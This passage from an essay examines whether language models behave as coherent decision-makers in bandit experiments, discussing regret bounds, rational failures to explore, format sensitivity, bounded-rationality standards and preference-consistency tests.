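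Good bandit algorithms can also violate coherence. Suppose Thompson sampling starts with uniform priors on two arms and tries each once, getting 0 from the first and 1 from the second. The expected rewards are now 1/3 and 2/3. If only one round remains, the algorithm still picks the first arm with probability 1/6. That choice lowers its expected reward by 1/3, and it can't use the information it gains. A coherent agent that had those beliefs and wanted reward would always pick the second arm.

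### What the guarantees imply after 100 rounds

The two-armed example showed how weak UCB's guarantee is in short runs, and over the 100 rounds of GPT-4's five-armed bandit it is weaker still. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer's standard bound for UCB, in the version they call UCB1, is

8 ln T · Σ (1/Δₐ) + (1 + π²/3) · Σ Δₐ,

where both sums run over the arms that are not the best and Δₐ is the gap of arm a. Four of the five arms have a gap of 0.2, so after 100 rounds the first term is about 737 and the second about 3, for a total of 740. The worst possible regret is 20. The bound does not fall below the worst possible regret until roughly round 7,100.

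Sublinear regret by itself implies even less about a short run. An agent could pick a bad arm for 100 rounds and then switch to UCB, and its regret would still grow sublinearly.

Full-information guarantees are tighter. Park and colleagues' tests had two options, 25 rounds and losses from 0 to 10. Under those conditions, the regret bound for exponential weights is about 29, while the worst possible regret is 250. Low regret in these tests indicates that GPT-4 performed well, but it doesn't show whether the model's choices were consistent.

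### Coherent agents that stop learning

High regret is just as poor a guide to incoherence. The classic result comes from *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974), an economics paper that treats a shop's possible prices as arms. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, recount Rothschild's finding that a seller who follows the optimal policy with a finite set of prices may never learn the truth about demand. This result depends on the assumption that the seller discounts future profits.

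In a simple example, one arm is known to pay 0.5 every round, and the other pays 1 with a fixed probability of either 0.6 or 0.4. The agent initially considers both values equally likely. It becomes more confident in the uncertain arm after each success and less confident after each failure. The optimal policy is to play the uncertain arm until failures outnumber successes by a certain margin, then switch to the known arm. The agent never switches back, because playing the known arm gives it no new information about the other.

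The margin depends on the discount factor, the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now:

| Discount factor | Margin at which the agent gives up | Chance of giving up on an arm that pays with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 | 44% |
| 0.95 | 3 | 30% |
| 0.99 | 6 | 9% |

An agent that gives up on the better arm loses 0.1 in every later round, so its regret grows linearly even though each choice maximized its expected discounted reward. Sanxing Chen and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95 when they trained Qwen 2.5 on bandits.

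Learning can also stop when an agent can choose any value in a continuous range, such as a price. In one of Harrison and colleagues' examples, the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. Both formulas give 0.5 at a price of 1, so seeing a sale or a refusal at that price doesn't help the seller tell which is right. A seller who maximizes immediate revenue and gives the second formula a probability of 2/3 will charge 1 and keep charging it. The best price is about 0.78 under the first formula and 1.33 under the second, so the seller's price is wrong in either case, and the seller never learns whether it is too high or too low.

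Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, prove that such traps can persist when the agent gives the future a small enough positive weight. If the discount factor is close to 1, choosing such an uninformative option is generally a mistake.

### Whether the instructions rule this out

Experimenters can reply that Krishnamurthy and colleagues told the models how many rounds there would be and asked them to maximize total reward. Under those instructions, a reward in round 100 is worth as much as one in round 1.

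An agent that discounts future rewards can have much less reason to explore than one that wants the highest total. Suppose one arm gives 0.6 every round. The other gives the same reward every round, but the agent doesn't know what it is: there is a 30% chance that it is 1 and a 70% chance that it is 0. Trying the second arm once loses 0.3 on average, but there is a 30% chance that the agent can then earn an extra 0.4 in every later round. An agent with a discount factor below about 0.71 should never try it. An agent that wants the highest total should try it if there are at least four rounds. With 100 rounds, that agent should try it unless it thinks the chance of a 1 is below about 1.5%.

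If the model adopts the goal it was given, the instructions rule out discounting, but they do not fix its prior beliefs. The prompt for the five-armed bandit does not indicate how much the buttons are likely to differ, and an agent that expects them to be nearly equal has little reason to explore. Even with more ordinary beliefs, the optimal policy for 100 rounds would sometimes abandon the best arm after bad luck. Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not include that policy in their comparison, so suffix failures do not measure departures from it.

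Some of GPT-4's behavior with the basic prompt is harder to excuse in this way, because it stayed for long stretches with buttons that did not have the best average. A coherent agent would do this only if it had favored those colors from the start, strongly enough to outweigh the results. Shuffling the colors and comparing runs would show whether GPT-4 had such a preference. Without that test, the suffix failures are good evidence of poor exploration but only weak evidence of incoherence.

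### The same results in a list and in a table

A more direct test of coherence is to change how the history is presented. In a stochastic bandit, a table of each arm's pull count and average reward contains everything relevant from the full list of past choices and rewards, so a coherent agent should choose the same way whether it sees the table or the list.

For GPT-4, the difference in suffix failures between the two formats could easily be due to chance. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' single-decision tests of GPT-3.5 give clearer evidence, because the model's own earlier choices could not influence the history. In those tests, GPT-3.5 made greedy choices about twice as often when the history was shown as a table as when it was shown as a list.

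Not every effect of format is evidence of incoherence. When GPT-4 was given only the total losses in Park and colleagues' alternating sequence, it lacked the order of the losses, and an agent with less information may coherently choose differently.

The best objection is that a list and a table contain the same information only for a reader with unlimited time. The axioms assume logical omniscience, meaning that an agent recognizes everything that follows from what it knows. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that we cannot expect probability estimates made with limited computation to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation. An agent that has to guess the averages from a long list may reasonably act differently when someone supplies them.

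This objection fits the evidence well. GPT-4 often could not find the best average in a list, while GPT-5-mini always could. In Karim and Keon's protein search, a summary of past readings barely changed how often three newer models repeated a measurement. If miscounting causes the inconsistency, models that read their history more accurately should be less inconsistent. These results suggest that they are, although they come from different tasks.

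Another objection is that a model's choices under different prompts don't come from a single agent. A language model continues the text it receives, so one prompt may lead it to imitate a careful statistician and another an impatient gambler. If so, conflicting choices across prompts are no more evidence of incoherence than a disagreement between two people.

The same doubt applies within a run, since each round is a separate query. *How to incentivize self-interested agents to explore when they prefer to exploit?* (2024) describes a line of people who each choose once and tell those after them what they earned. The first person takes the option with the higher expected reward. If that option pays more than the other is expected to, everyone else takes it too, and nobody learns whether the other was better. Each person chooses coherently, but the group fails to explore. A model that treated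 every query as if only that round mattered would produce the same record.

However, if the objection is right and each prompt evokes a different agent, then good or bad results under one prompt show little about "the model". Claims that a model chooses coherently then fail along with claims that it does not. Sensitivity to wording is still a practical problem for anyone who deploys a model, whatever the explanation.

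In Goodyear and colleagues' routing game, the routes that avoid the bridge are dominated in any single round. The number of drivers on the bridge doubled when a program replaced the payoffs in their history with regrets, which the drivers could have worked out themselves. A driver might avoid the bridge in the hope that others would do the same. That could explain a steady refusal, but it does not easily explain the doubling.

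### Choices against the model's own values

Gemma 2's knowing-doing gap looks like a contradiction within a single answer. In the test by Schmied and colleagues, the model computed UCB values correctly and then usually chose a button other than the one with the highest value. If those values represent the model's preferences, it acted against them.

But UCB's values are scores from an algorithm that the model was told to use, not expected utilities. A coherent agent with different beliefs might do better by ignoring them, so a model that ignores them has failed to follow instructions but has not necessarily chosen incoherently. A fairer test would be to ask the model how much it expects to earn from each button over the remaining rounds, and then check whether it picks the button with the highest estimate.

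Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned model contradicted its own values in a way that is harder to explain by beliefs about the arms. It did so much less often when the researchers raised every reward by 1, even though this does not change which arm is best. The model's trouble with negative averages is again a limit on computation, but its choices were still inconsistent.

### When names count as evidence

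Outside the laboratory, an option's name carries information, and a coherent agent uses it. Austin and colleagues are therefore too strict when they treat any influence of the name as a departure from correct choice because only past choices and rewards matter in a classical bandit.

A model can coherently stay with an arm because of its name if it trusts the name enough. Suppose the arm called "Highest Reward" pays 25 in the first of ten rounds, and another arm pays either 50 or nothing. If the other arm pays 50, switching gains 25 in each of the nine remaining rounds, or 225 in total. If it pays nothing, trying it once loses 25. Staying is therefore right only if the chance that the other arm is better is below 10%. Qwen3-32B often stayed with the worst arm throughout, which was coherent if it trusted the label that much. Such trust is harder to defend after a warning that names might mislead,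 and Qwen still did much worse than UCB when given that warning.

The extra exploration after negative rewards can also be coherent if the model expected a reward of about zero from an untried arm. That expectation may be poor for these bandits, but choices based on poor expectations can still be coherent.

### A standard for agents with limited computation

If the axioms demand more computation than any real agent has, a weaker standard may be more suitable. Low regret is a candidate, since an agent can achieve it without knowing everything its information implies. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a related standard, also based on how an agent learns over a long series of decisions.

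They begin with a choice between a guaranteed payoff of 0.6 and an option that pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Bayesian decision theory recommends computing the digit and choosing accordingly. Nobody can do that, and the sensible choice is surely the 0.6. Their theory supports this choice for an agent that has faced many such bets.

In each round the agent picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

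1. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent tests it again and again by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Together these conditions rule out permanent lock-in. Suppose an agent has settled on an arm that yields 0.4 on average while another yields 0.6. By the first condition, its estimates can average no more than about 0.4. Now suppose one hypothesis recommends the better arm and promises 0.59. The agent has to keep testing it, and the tests yield 0.6 on average, so the total shortfall from the promised reward never builds up. The agent must eventually raise its estimate to 0.59, and the first condition then requires it to earn about that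 much on average.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent can meet the conditions by holding an auction in every round. The hypotheses bid their promised rewards, up to the limit of their wealth. The winner makes the choice, pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of wealth, but a small allowance lets them bid again later. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that if the agent can efficiently identify an option that always guarantees a given reward, its long-run average reward will be at least that high. It therefore cannot lose money indefinitely to someone who exploits its inconsistencies.

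Although this resembles a no-regret guarantee, Oesterheld and colleagues argue against requiring low regret. In one of their examples, the environment can predict the agent. If the agent picks option A with probability p, then A pays 1/4 + p/2, and B pays p/4 more than A. Always picking A earns 3/4 per round with a regret of 1/4, while always picking B earns 1/4 with no regret. Minimizing regret in this example therefore means earning as little as possible. Policy regret corrects the same problem for opponents that remember past play.

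They also object that low regret can require an agent to randomize, as it does against Park and colleagues' adaptive adversary. They think it odd for a theory of rationality to depend on whether an agent has access to random numbers. Their own agents can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where regret-minimizing agents end up defecting.

The theory has a serious weakness as a standard for language models. Its conditions concern only the limit of infinitely many rounds, so an agent that meets them may do anything in the first hundred or even million rounds, and no experiment could show that a model violates them. The researchers accept this limitation in exchange for a theory that applies to agents in general, and they leave open whether stronger conditions could also ensure coherence. Two other difficulties are that the agent needs more computation than the hypotheses it judges,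 and that a language model that starts each task with an empty history has no long run in which to learn.

Russell and Subramanian's alternative is bounded optimality, which judges an agent's program by whether any other program that could run on the same machine would do better. This standard applies to short runs, and averaging a model's reward over many bandits is a rough step towards it. Using it requires deciding which environments count and how often each occurs, and finding the best program is usually too hard. But it measures the agent against how well it could have done with the resources it had, which is what matters in a 100-round experiment.

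### Testing preferences directly

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the axioms without a learning task. They asked language models to choose between pairs of described outcomes and fitted a utility to each outcome. Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The utilities of lotteries also came close to the expected utilities of their outcomes, as the axioms require.

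These results concern a different part of coherence from the bandit results. The models read descriptions of the outcomes and had nothing to find out, so the tests did not show whether they update beliefs correctly or value information. A model could rank outcomes without cycles and still abandon the best of five buttons in a bandit task. The method can also hide inconsistency caused by the order in which outcomes are presented. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always chose the first outcome would count as indifferent.

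An older experiment by Hayes and colleagues combined learning with a test of preference, and the models did worse in it. They sometimes preferred an option that had paid less because it had looked better than the others in its group. The payoffs were in the prompt, so reward maximization cannot explain that preference.
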